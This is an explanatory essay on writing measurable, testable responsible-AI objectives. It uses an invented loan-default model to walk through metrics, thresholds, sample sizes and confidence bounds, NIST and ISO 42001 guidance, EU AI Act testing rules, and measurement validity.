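# Measurable, testable objectives for responsible AI at each phase of development

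## What is a measurable objective for responsible AI, and who asks for one?

"Responsible AI" commonly refers to efforts to make artificial intelligence systems safe, secure, fair and open to scrutiny as well as good at their tasks. Standards bodies and legislators want developers to pursue those qualities through objectives. An objective states in writing what a system, or the organisation that develops it, must achieve for one of those qualities. It is measurable if a test could show that the developer has not met it.

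"The system shall be fair" fails that condition. Suppose a lender builds a model that flags loan applicants who are likely to default (the lender and its figures are invented). If the model flags more young applicants than old ones, one colleague may call it unfair and another may answer that young borrowers do default more often. They can't use the sentence to settle who is right, because it doesn't define fairness. The lender could instead write, "On 10,000 past loans that the developers kept out of training, the share of good borrowers whom the model wrongly flags shall differ by no more than two percentage points between applicants under 30 and the rest." Anyone who has the loans and the model can check whether it meets this objective, and may find that it doesn't. A critic may still think that the objective measures the wrong thing, but can now object to a specific measure.

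In the longer statement, the gap between the two age groups is the metric, a defined procedure that yields a number or a grade. Two percentage points is the threshold, the value that separates acceptable from unacceptable. The comparison on those 10,000 loans is the acceptance test, whose result determines whether the lender has met the objective.

Vague requirements are common even in official documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives "the system shall respect the privacy of its users" as a sample system requirement. The sample illustrates what a team should draw out of the people concerned early in a project, and most of the work of making it testable comes later.

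### The qualities and the phases

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, provides a widely used list of seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system. The table summarizes each characteristic and gives a question it raises about the loan model.

| Characteristic | Meaning | A question about the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it without failure | Do the applicants it flags really default more often? |
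| Safe | It does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Could its errors cost a borrower a home? |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attack and copes with unexpected events | Can an applicant find out which false entry removes the flag? |
| Accountable and transparent | People can learn about the system and its outputs, and someone answers for them | Does a refused applicant know that a model played a part? |
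| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what the output means | Can a loan officer tell why the model flagged this person? |
| Privacy-enhanced | It respects people's control over information about themselves | Could an outsider recover a past borrower's income from the model? |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | It avoids discrimination and keeps harmful bias in check | Does it wrongly flag one group more often than another? |

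NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for the other characteristics, which makes sense because a model that cannot predict default should not be used to refuse loans, however private or well explained it is. "Valid" here describes a system, but the term validity is also used for whether a metric captures the concept behind it. NIST also warns that a system can give balanced predictions across demographic groups and still be inaccessible to people with disabilities, so a good score on one metric rarely covers a whole characteristic. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and exact thresholds to human judgment.

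An AI system's lifecycle has six phases. In planning and design, the lender decides what the model is for and what would count as failure. Data collection and preparation here means gathering past loans and recording how each one ended. During model building, developers train candidate models on those data. During verification and validation, testers check the chosen model against its requirements. In deployment, the lender begins using the model with real applicants, and operation and monitoring lasts from then until the lender retires it. In practice, the phases don't always run in order, since a failed test can send everyone back to the data.

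Objectives can also be divided into outcome and process objectives. An outcome objective concerns how the system behaves or what it causes, like the two-point limit above. A process objective concerns what the developer does, such as "a reviewer from outside the development team shall sign the fairness test before release". Process objectives can be measurable too, since a signature is either there or missing. They are easier to check than outcome objectives and available from the first day of a project, before there is a model to test, but a developer can hold every review on time and still release a model that treats people badly.

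### The loan model and its errors

Most outcome objectives for a model like this are based on a few counts. The lender takes 10,000 past loans for which it knows whether the borrower defaulted, withholds that information from the model, and has the model flag the borrowers it predicts will default.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 700 | 900 | 1,600 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 8,100 | 8,400 |
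| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

"Positive" in this vocabulary means that the predicted event occurs, so a default is a positive, odd as that sounds. The 700 borrowers whom the model flagged and who did default are true positives. The 900 whom it flagged and who repaid are false positives, and in real use they are the people who might lose a loan for no good reason. Four figures follow:

- The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome: 1,000 of 10,000, or 10 per cent.
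- The true positive rate is the share of actual defaulters whom the model flags: 700 of 1,000, or 70 per cent.
- The false positive rate is the share of good borrowers whom it wrongly flags: 900 of 9,000, or 10 per cent.
- Precision is the share of flagged borrowers who really default: 700 of 1,600, or about 44 per cent.

It is easy to mix up the last two. A false positive rate of 10 per cent sounds as if one flag in ten were wrong, when in fact more than half of them are. The reason is that good borrowers outnumber defaulters nine to one, so even a small share of them makes a large crowd. With *b* for the base rate, *t* for the true positive rate and *f* for the false positive rate:

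precision = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

If the economy improves until only 5 per cent of borrowers default, and the model's true and false positive rates stay the same, precision drops to 0.035 / (0.035 + 0.095), or about 27 per cent. An objective that fixes precision therefore depends partly on the borrowers, and the lender could miss it without changing the model.

Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are right, is an even worse guide. The loan model gets 8,800 of 10,000 cases right, or 88 per cent, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 90 per cent.

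### What the voluntary frameworks ask for

*Information technology* (2023), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, is the best-known standard on managing AI and is usually called by its number, 42001. It sets requirements for the policies, roles and procedures of any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI. It defines an objective as a "result to be achieved" and performance as a "measurable result". A note adds that the findings may be qualitative or quantitative, so a grade from a panel of reviewers can count. Another note extends performance to the results of using AI systems and the results of the management system itself, so the definition covers both outcome and process objectives.

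Clause 6.2 requires the organisation to set AI objectives and make them measurable where practicable. An organisation may therefore conclude that it cannot practicably measure explainability, for example, and keep an untestable objective for it. The clause follows a template that ISO also uses for management standards in other fields, such as information security, so the qualifier is not evidence of a considered judgement about AI. Clause 6.1.1 requires criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, and the organisation sets these criteria itself too.

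Control A.6.1.2, as AvISO, a British consultancy on management standards, restates it, requires the organisation to identify and document objectives for responsible development, take them into account, and build measures to achieve them into the development life cycle. In the guidance's example, an organisation that names fairness as an objective should incorporate it into the requirements specification, data acquisition and conditioning, model training, and verification and validation. It may also have to prescribe a particular tool or method for testing for unwanted bias. The lender therefore cannot leave fairness to a check in the last week before release, because if the loan records hold very few borrowers under 30, it will learn little from the two-point comparison.

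Conformity with 42001 concerns an organisation's practices. The standard sets no threshold for any property of a model, so a lender could in principle conform while its model performs poorly, as long as it had set objectives, checked whether it met them and acted on what it found.

NIST's framework is also voluntary, but it focuses more closely on the system itself. Under its Map function, a team lists the system's risks in the setting where people will use it. *Measure*, part of the framework's accompanying Playbook, then has the team choose metrics for those risks, starting with the most significant. NIST suggests that the team set acceptable limits for performance, such as limits on the distribution of errors, and plan corrective action for when the system goes beyond them. The team should record why it chose each metric and which others it considered and dropped. People who did not build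 the system should take part in the regular assessments.

NIST also asks teams to document which risks and characteristics they will not or cannot measure, and to justify each omission. Without this record, an outsider reading a clean test report can't tell whether a characteristic passed or was never tested.

The NIST framework requires more for safety than for fairness or privacy. The full wording of its safety item requires the organisation to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk is within the organisation's tolerance. This is an outcome objective, although the organisation sets the tolerance itself. The fairness and privacy items are process objectives: the organisation has to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results, and examine privacy risk and document it. The lender could satisfy the fairness item by finding and documenting a ten-point gap between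 age groups, without reducing it. Elsewhere, NIST calls for a decision on whether the system achieves its stated objectives and whether development should proceed, but that decision would take the gap into account only if the lender had already stated a fairness objective.

### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act is binding, and its testing requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including the loan model. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of worked examples, lists as high-risk a system that scores a person's creditworthiness from payment behaviour and income to support decisions on consumer credit or mortgages. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose. A very similar model that the same lender ran on loans it had already granted, solely to monitor its own exposure, would not be high-risk under this category.

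Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that develops it or markets it under its own name, to manage risks throughout the lifecycle and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Under paragraph 8 of the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must test the system before it goes on the market or into service, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. "Prior defined" stops a provider from choosing a pass mark after seeing the results. The article does not define "probabilistic", but the natural reading is a limit on how often something may go wrong rather than a ban on any error.

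The article specifies no metric or number, so the provider can choose both. If the lender sets a maximum false positive rate of 10 per cent in advance, the loan model narrowly passes. If the lender instead requires a precision of at least 50 per cent, the same model fails on the same 10,000 loans. Both objectives look reasonable, and a provider that roughly knows how its model performs can guess which one to choose so that the model passes.

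The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in each throughout their lifecycle. The provider must also declare the levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. This helps a bank that buys the loan model from a supplier, because it can rerun the test on its own customers and compare the results. The declaration's usefulness depends on the metric, though, and a supplier that declared "88 per cent accurate" would be telling its customers very little.

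Robustness is harder to define measurably. Article 15 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults but sets no threshold. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis, interprets both robustness and cybersecurity as resilience against disruptions of performance, and examines the difficulties that machine-learning research raises for implementing these provisions. The Act leaves part of the problem to the Commission, which must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

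### What is in force

As of early December 2026, neither article binds anyone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of Articles 9 and 15, but it postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as those in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were late.

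If the lender puts its model into service before December 2027, the requirements will apply only if the model's design later changes significantly. The amending regulation also lets the Commission limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 for products where another EU law gives at least equal protection. A system that meets certain conditions under the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products will count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

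The missing standards matter because they are supposed to specify what the articles leave open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one whose reference the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal, has a "presumption of conformity". The European Commission explains that the authorities must then prove that the system breaks the rules. The Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for such standards in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then the extended August 2025 deadline, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service last updated on 21 October 2026.

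EN 18286, on quality management, became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. CEN and CENELEC had adopted it in July. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links it mainly to Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which governs how a provider organises its work. A lender that follows the standard is therefore presumed to meet the Act's requirements for its procedures, but not those for its model's accuracy. The standards on accuracy, robustness and risk management (the last drafted as prEN 18228) were still in development. ISO/IEC 42001, which CEN adopted as a European standard in March 2026, does not fill the gap either. The Commission holds that its goals and definitions do not match the quality management system that the Act requires. For general-purpose models, the Commission points developers to a voluntary Code of Practice.

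NIST is also revising its 2023 framework and will update the Playbook afterwards, so the wording of the Measure function may change.

For now, a European lender that wants to prepare has to choose its own metrics and thresholds. The remaining standards will probably settle many of those choices in practice once they arrive, so it matters who drafts them and how openly. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that on 27 November 2026 the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the drafting.

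## How does a value such as fairness become something that can be measured?

A lender that has to choose its own metrics needs a way to turn fairness into a number and to check whether that number still reflects fairness. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with democracy, ideology and social status, which nobody can observe directly. They call such an idea a construct and infer it from things they can observe. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this approach to AI. They write mainly about generative systems, which produce text or images, but note that the approach also works for other kinds of machine learning.

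### Four levels, from a concept to a count

Wallach and colleagues adapt their four-level framework from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. The first level is the background concept, the full range of meanings people attach to a word. A team chooses among these meanings and writes an explicit definition, the "systematized concept", which has to connect the idea to something observable. The team then builds measurement instruments, such as guidelines for human annotators, a scoring rule or a program that sorts text. Finally, it applies the instruments to data to get the measurements.

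The main example is text that demeans social groups. Suppose a company wants to know how much of it a chatbot produces. The background concept covers every social group and everything anyone might mean by "demeaning", so the team first limits it to women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then adopts a definition from earlier research, which covers text with dehumanizing or offensive associations and text that otherwise threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two careful readers could still disagree about many sentences, so the team draws on social psychology, sociolinguistics and similar fields to identify a few linguistic patterns that a reader can point to. The text may equate a group with an animal, an object or a disease, call for treating its members like animals, or describe them as having the qualities of an object.

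For each pattern, the team defines an indicator, which is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. The sum of the indicators measures the amount of demeaning text in that output, so an answer that compares a group to an animal twice and to a disease once scores three. Adding the indicators involves a judgement, because it gives a comparison with furniture the same weight as a call to treat people like animals.

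The steps so far require no annotators or code. Now the team has to decide who will count the linguistic patterns. Sociolinguists know how to spot them, and members of the chosen groups may notice things that others miss. Crowdworkers, whom companies pay for small online tasks, cost less but may need more training. Whoever does the counting needs guidelines that define each pattern with examples and counterexamples, and the team needs trial rounds to find out where annotators disagree. An earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2024), uses a trained classifier instead of people. A language model can also do the judging, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) examines such judges by the same standards that social scientists use for other instruments.

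The team also has to choose which outputs to count. To estimate how often a typical user sees demeaning text, it should sample ordinary conversations. To find weaknesses to repair, it may prefer conversations in which people tried to provoke the chatbot, where the same instruments will probably give a much higher total. An unreleased chatbot has no ordinary conversations to sample. Replaying messages that users sent to an older chatbot doesn't solve this, because what people type depends on what the system has just answered. Some developers simulate users instead, but then have to check that the simulated users behave like real ones.

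The same four levels fit the two-point objective for the loan model.

| Level | Demeaning text | The loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people mean by demeaning a social group | Everything people mean by treating borrowers fairly |
| Explicit definition | Certain linguistic patterns about three groups, counted and added up | Good borrowers under 30 are no more and no less likely than other good borrowers to get a wrong flag |
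| Instruments | Annotators, guidelines and a procedure for adding | 10,000 past loans, a rule for what counts as default, dates of birth and a script that compares the rates |
| Measurements | Three occurrences in one answer | A gap of, say, 1.4 percentage points |

The lender makes choices here that the 1.4 does not show. It might count a loan as in default after one missed payment or after three. Its past loans include only people it accepted, but it will use the model on everyone who applies. Someone could also reject the lender's definition of fairness and hold, for instance, that fairness means offering loans to an equal share of each age group.

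Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often go straight from the background concept to the instruments. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests for stereotyping in language models, came with only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as one. If they disagreed, the score mixes two concepts in unknown proportions. A similar gap affects tests of whether a model regurgitates its training data, which matters for privacy and copyright. Researchers have to decide how long a copied passage must be to count, perhaps 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) or 50, and the same model can have different regurgitation rates under the two cut-offs.

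### Repeatable and still wrong

A metric may lack reliability, so that repeating the measurement gives a different result although nothing has changed. It may also lack validity, which means it does not capture the concept it is meant to measure.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) describes an unreliable measure of teachers' effectiveness. Many US school districts rate teachers with statistical models that infer effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much. The paper also discusses the British benefits system Universal Credit, which measured a claimant's monthly income over a period that began when the person applied. If one monthly salary of £1,000 arrived on 30 March and the next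 on 29 April, the system could treat them as one month's income of £2,000 and cut the benefit. The developers could have found this problem by shifting the start date and checking whether the measured income stayed the same.

Small groups cause a less visible kind of unreliability. Suppose that only 200 of the 9,000 good borrowers in the lender's test are under 30, and that the true false positive rate is 10 per cent for both age groups. The standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a chance deviation, is then

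√(0.1 × 0.9 / 200 + 0.1 × 0.9 / 8,800) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points. This is as large as the lender's threshold, so a perfectly even-handed model could fail on one sample of loans and pass on the next.

More loans would solve that problem but would not improve validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe models that US health-care organisations use to select patients for programmes of extra care. The programmes are meant for the patients with the greatest needs, but many of the models predict future costs of care instead. Such a model can give the same patient the same score every time and predict costs accurately on new records. However, patients with poor access to care cost less than equally ill patients with good access. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analysed one of these models and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients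 with similar predicted costs did not have similar health. Running the model again or checking its predictions against actual costs would not have revealed this.

The same substitution occurs elsewhere. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending. It therefore counts false arrests and misses crimes that lead to no arrest. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021), by Abigail Jacobs, gives the example of using past salary to measure the quality of an employee. The lender could make a similar mistake if it recorded a default whenever a branch sent an account to debt collectors, and branch staff gave older customers more time to pay. Its records would overstate defaults among the young. Both the model and the fairness test would rely on those records, so the test could consistently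 show a reassuring gap of 1.4 points when the true gap was different.

No single test establishes validity. Wallach and colleagues list seven kinds of evidence for it, which Jacobs and Wallach had earlier collected from political science, education and psychology. The table gives an example of how a metric might fail on each.

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
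| Face | The definition and the results look plausible | A colleague notices that the patterns for demeaning text leave out common slurs |
| Content | The metric covers the relevant parts of the concept and nothing else | Income alone stands in for social status, so a wealthy artist with a low income ranks too low |
| Convergent | The results agree with those of other, already validated measures of the concept | A teacher with excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents gets a low score from a model |
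| Discriminant | The results do not follow some different concept | Scores for mathematical reasoning vary with how often particular numbers occur in the training data |
| Predictive | The results predict related facts that played no part in calculating them | Patients with the same predicted costs turn out to differ in health |
| Hypothesis | The results bear out what researchers already know about the concept | Demeaning text is a known source of complaints, but the counts show no connection with complaints |
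| Consequential | The effects of measuring, and of using the results, are acceptable | A filter that relies on the counts blocks people with disabilities who want help writing about their own lives |

These checks can mislead when a team applies them mechanically. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that treats arrests as crimes, and this agreement would look like convergent validity even though both tools shared the same flaw. Validity is also a matter of degree and depends on how the metric is used. Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, though they would demand stronger evidence when more is at stake. A metric good enough to compare two drafts of the loan model may not be good enough to defend a refusal in court.

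### Two older methods

Philosophers of technology and software engineers had already built methods for turning a general aim into something testable. In *Design for values* (2024), Van de Poel sets out a hierarchy he first proposed in 2013, with values at the top, norms that specify what a value requires in a particular setting in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) describes a lecture in which he used housing for hens as an example. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that a hen should have enough living space, and one requirement under that norm is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen.

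An inspector with a tape measure can check that requirement. A designer can also work up the hierarchy, asking "for the sake of what" each requirement exists. If there is no good answer, the requirement may be pointless, or may serve a value that nobody has stated. When someone at the lecture asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing a battery cage at all, Van de Poel acknowledged that his method does not cover what to build. The lender could likewise meet every requirement for its loan model without asking whether a model should influence these decisions.

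Each step down the hierarchy involves choices and is not a deduction. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide that applies the hierarchy to users' autonomy, describes the link between layers as translation. The biggest choice, which conception of the value to use, often comes before the first norm. Van de Poel gives three conceptions of privacy and shows how each would change a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, users need an interface for deciding who sees what, and for changing their minds. If it means following the norms of each setting, under which people happily tell their doctor things they would not tell their employer, the app has to regulate flows of data according to those norms. The Delft institute's post criticises the three-level diagram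 because it has no level for this choice of conception, and proposes a fourth. That seems right, and the missing level is close to the explicit definition in Wallach and colleagues' framework.

Goal-question-metric came out of software engineering, where Victor Basili and colleagues first used it to evaluate defects in software projects at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. Basili (1989) explains in *Software Development* that a team sets a goal, refines it into questions that data could answer, and derives the metrics and data needed to answer each question. According to the University of Maryland's slide *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm*, a goal has to specify the object of study, the characteristic of interest, the point of view and the purpose, all in relation to a particular environment.

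For the loan model, the goal might be to assess wrong flags by age, from the applicants' point of view, to decide whether to release the model at this lender. One question would be whether good borrowers under 30 are wrongly flagged more often than older ones, measured by the gap in false positive rates. Another would be whether loan officers correct wrong flags equally often for both groups, which would require a record of overruled flags that the lender may not keep. From the lender's point of view, the questions would focus more on lost business, and precision might be the most important metric.

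*The Goal/Question/Metric Method*, a handbook by engineers who used the approach in industry, grew partly out of a measurement programme that had no clear goal and lacked data that people turned out to need. In this method, teams start with a goal, derive questions from it, and choose metrics that will answer those questions. They write down the results they expect before collecting any data, then use the data to answer the questions and judge whether the goal was met.

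This is the method's main advantage over van de Poel's hierarchy, which gives the reasons behind a requirement but offers less guidance on what to do with the results. The hierarchy is better for locating disagreement. People may differ over whether a value is relevant, how much it matters compared with others, what it means, or what it requires in this case, and each kind of disagreement calls for a different conversation. Wallach and colleagues add systematic checks of validity, which matter most when a value cannot be measured directly.

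All three methods require judgement at the same step, when somebody decides what a general word such as "fairness" means in a particular case. Basili concedes that refining goals into questions is complex and takes experience. He wants customers, developers and managers to contribute to the goals, and the handbook relies especially on developers' knowledge. That makes sense for software defects, but it would leave out the applicants whom the loan model flags, who don't work for the lender and aren't yet its customers.

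### What researchers have measured so far

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) reviews 791 measures, from 257 papers, that computing researchers had proposed for ethical principles such as fairness, privacy and dignity. The team searched two large collections of computing papers for work published between January 2017 and August 2023, followed citations to some earlier papers, and asked three experts for more, and stopped collecting in February 2024. At least two researchers screened each of 1,618 titles and abstracts.

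Fairness accounted for 46.4 per cent of the measures, transparency for 21.1, privacy for 14.2 and trust for 10.6. The rest concerned dignity, sustainability and five other principles. Most measures examined a single part of a system. Of all measures, 57.3 per cent assessed the model and 42.6 per cent its output, and some assessed both. A quarter assessed how people interact with the output. Researchers study what they have at hand, and a model and a dataset are much easier to get than access to the applicants a lender has refused.

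Rismani and colleagues connect measures with their purpose using a chain of terms from safety engineering. An attribute is an observable property of a system or one of its parts. A measure quantifies the attribute, and a criterion sets the threshold. When the attribute fails the criterion, the system is in a hazardous state, or hazard, which could lead to a bad experience, or harm.

In the loan model, the attribute is how wrong flags are distributed across age groups, the measure is the gap in false positive rates, and the criterion is the two-point threshold. A gap of five points would be a hazard. The harm occurs when a 26-year-old who would have repaid can't get a loan, or has to borrow elsewhere at a worse rate. A loan officer may prevent this by overruling the flag, but it is more likely if every other lender in town uses a similar model.

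The papers were weak at both ends of this chain. Only 213 of the measures (26.9 per cent) came with an explicit criterion, and few of those came with a discussion of suitable thresholds. Most of the criteria concerned fairness and required some kind of equality between groups. Real systems rarely achieve exact equality, so practitioners use rules of thumb, such as requiring a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80 per cent of the most advantaged group's. For transparency, a typical criterion was that good explanations should be sparse, with no indication of how sparse. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that not every measure needs a criterion, but a developer cannot build an acceptance test without one, and choosing one is a separate problem.

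They also found no case in which researchers had empirically traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced, and none of the papers discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. The measures may still predict harm, but the papers had not established that they do. The search focused on peer-reviewed computing research, so it could easily have missed a follow-up study in a medical or economics journal. Assigning measures to hazards and harms also took a lot of interpretation. Since the papers date from before 2024, the review provides little information about the tests that developers have since devised for general-purpose models. It is still good evidence that a metric can be popular in the research literature without having been shown to protect anyone.

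### Whether numbers empty a value of its meaning

A more basic objection is that anyone who turns fairness or dignity into a count may keep the word but lose most of what it meant in centuries of argument. A participant in van de Poel's lecture made the milder point that the things we can easily measure are not necessarily the valuable ones. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several ways that can conflict, so measuring it requires taking a side. They argue that if this choice is built into a formula, the people the system is most likely to affect will find it hard to take part in what is really a dispute about values.

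Wallach and colleagues reply that an explicit definition makes this easier. Their 2024 paper contrasts two understandings of hate speech: speech that promotes violence, and speech that denies vulnerable groups their basic standing. Somebody with no technical training can say which one a platform should use and why, but can do very little with a trained classifier that applies one of them implicitly. In the example of demeaning text, people with disabilities might read the list of patterns and point out that it omits a familiar one, being called "inspirational". They could do this before annotation starts, when the list is still easy to change.

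I find this reply convincing against hidden definitions, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will listen.

The lender can publish its definition, hear from young borrowers and keep the definition anyway. Van de Poel warns that a negotiated compromise may reflect the views of the most powerful parties. Wallach and colleagues concede that better measurements do not by themselves improve how companies build or use AI.

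But people can agree on a requirement without settling what fairness is. A consumer group may support the two-point limit because it thinks age should not count against anyone, while the lender's lawyers may support it because they fear a lawsuit. Leaving fairness undefined would also not preserve its meaning, because the loan model will wrongly flag some share of good borrowers in each age group whether or not anyone calculates that share.

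## What must an objective say before it can be tested?

People who agree on a definition may still disagree about whether a model has passed. Suppose the lender's first draft of an objective reads, "The model shall catch most borrowers who will default." Everyone may accept the true positive rate as the metric, but the head of lending may think 60 per cent is enough while an auditor expects 90. The developers may also have tested the model on loans from a year when few people lost their jobs.

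### The parts of an objective

The table rewrites the draft in nine parts.

| Part | Wording for the loan model | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Catching borrowers who will default, meaning that they miss three payments within 24 months | Developers count one missed payment as a default and testers count three |
| Population and conditions of use | Personal loans from 2024, from every branch, with the data as loan officers entered them | The model passes on records that somebody tidied by hand |
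| Metric | True positive rate | Developers report accuracy, which can reward a model for flagging nobody |
| Threshold | More than 70 per cent | "Most" means 51 per cent to one reader and 90 to another |
| Evidence and confidence | At least 400 defaulters whose loans played no part in training, and 95 per cent one-sided confidence | A lucky result on 20 defaulters counts as proof |
| Decision rule | The model passes if the lower confidence bound from a single run is above 70 per cent | The team repeats the test until the model passes |
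| Owner | The head of credit risk answers for the result, and testers from outside the development team run the test | Each department assumes that another one ran it |
| Date | By 31 March 2027 and before release, then after every retraining | The test slips until after the launch |
| Consequence of failure | The lender does not release the model, and a new attempt needs fresh loans | The lender files the bad result and releases the model anyway |

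Nearly three-quarters of the measures that Rismani and colleagues reviewed had no explicit threshold, so the fourth row would be blank for them.

For the third row, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (Piorkowski, Hind and Richards, 2022) says a metric should keep the same value when the system has not changed, improve when the model improves, and differ between two models only if the difference in risk is meaningful. Precision does poorly on the first criterion, because the loan model's precision fell from 44 to 27 per cent when fewer borrowers defaulted. The true positive rate does not depend on the base rate in this way.

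However, a model that flagged every borrower would catch all the defaulters and pass. The lender needs a second objective, perhaps a false positive rate of no more than 12 per cent, and must require the model to meet both in the same run. Testers also have to freeze the cut-off, the predicted probability of default above which the model flags someone, because if the developers lower it, the model catches more defaulters but wrongly flags more good borrowers.

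### Why sample size belongs in the wording

In the earlier test, the model flagged 700 of 1,000 defaulters, which is exactly 70 per cent and so does not exceed 70. Suppose the developers improve the model and the testers try the new version on fresh loans. Catching 300 of 400 defaulters would meet the objective, but catching 75 of 100 would not, even though both results are 75 per cent.

The difference lies in how far chance could have raised the score. With *r* for the observed rate and *n* for the number of defaulters, a common approximation for the lower confidence bound is

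*r* − 1.645 × √(*r*(1 − *r*) / *n*)

The square root is the standard error, and 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5 per cent in one tail of a bell curve. For 300 of 400, the bound is 0.75 − 1.645 × 0.0217, or about 71 per cent, which is above the threshold. For 75 of 100, it is 0.75 − 1.645 × 0.0433, or about 68 per cent, which is below it. An exact calculation puts the second bound nearer 67 per cent, but the first result still passes and the second still fails. "95 per cent confidence" means that a model whose true rate is 70 per cent would pass about one test in twenty.

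A small sample also makes a good model more likely to fail, so developers who believe in their model should want a large one. By the exact method, a model with a true rate of 75 per cent would pass fewer than 30 per cent of tests with 100 defaulters, about 70 per cent of tests with 400, and nearly all tests with 1,000.

The strength of the result depends on the number of defaulters in the test. If 10 per cent of borrowers default, the lender needs about 4,000 loans to find 400 defaulters, and more in a year when fewer default. If the objective specified only "a test on 4,000 loans", the testers could end up with 200 defaulters and a much weaker result.

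Repeated attempts weaken the evidence too. If a model with a true rate of exactly 70 per cent has a one-in-twenty chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, each on a fresh sample, is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The lender can limit the number of attempts in advance or require more confidence at each new attempt.

### Proving that something almost never happens

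Some objectives concern failures that should be very rare. The lender may want to show that its software attaches one applicant's score to another applicant's file in fewer than one case in 1,000. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of *p* or more with 95 per cent confidence, the lender needs enough trials to push that chance down to 5 per cent:

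(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is very close to −3. The required number of trials is therefore about 3/*p*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a rate of 0.1 per cent, the lender needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (the exact figure is 2,995). Conversely, after 500 trials without a failure, the lender can claim only that the failure rate is below about 3/500, or 0.6 per cent.

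If one failure occurs, the lender needs about 4,750 trials in total to support the same claim. It should decide beforehand whether a failure ends the test or extends it. A limit of one in a million would require three million trials without a failure, which is more than most organisations can run. For such limits, they have to rely partly on other evidence, such as an analysis of how the software could fail.

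The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Three thousand files from the same branch and in the same format could share a hidden weakness or strength, in which case the lender would learn much less from them than the formula implies.

### Which cases the result speaks for

The 400 defaulters in the lender's test represent future borrowers, but it is less clear what a language model's test questions represent. Evaluators usually test such models on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, the performance on exactly those questions, from generalized accuracy, the performance on the wider population of similar questions.

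The same answers support a firmer claim about benchmark accuracy than about generalized accuracy. The uncertainty in benchmark accuracy comes from a model answering the same question differently on different runs, and evaluators can reduce it by asking each question more times. Estimates of generalized accuracy also depend on which questions are in the benchmark, so repetition removes only part of their uncertainty. According to NIST's *New Report*, which introduces the work, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. An objective that requires a new model to beat an old one could therefore be met or missed depending on which kind of accuracy its author meant.

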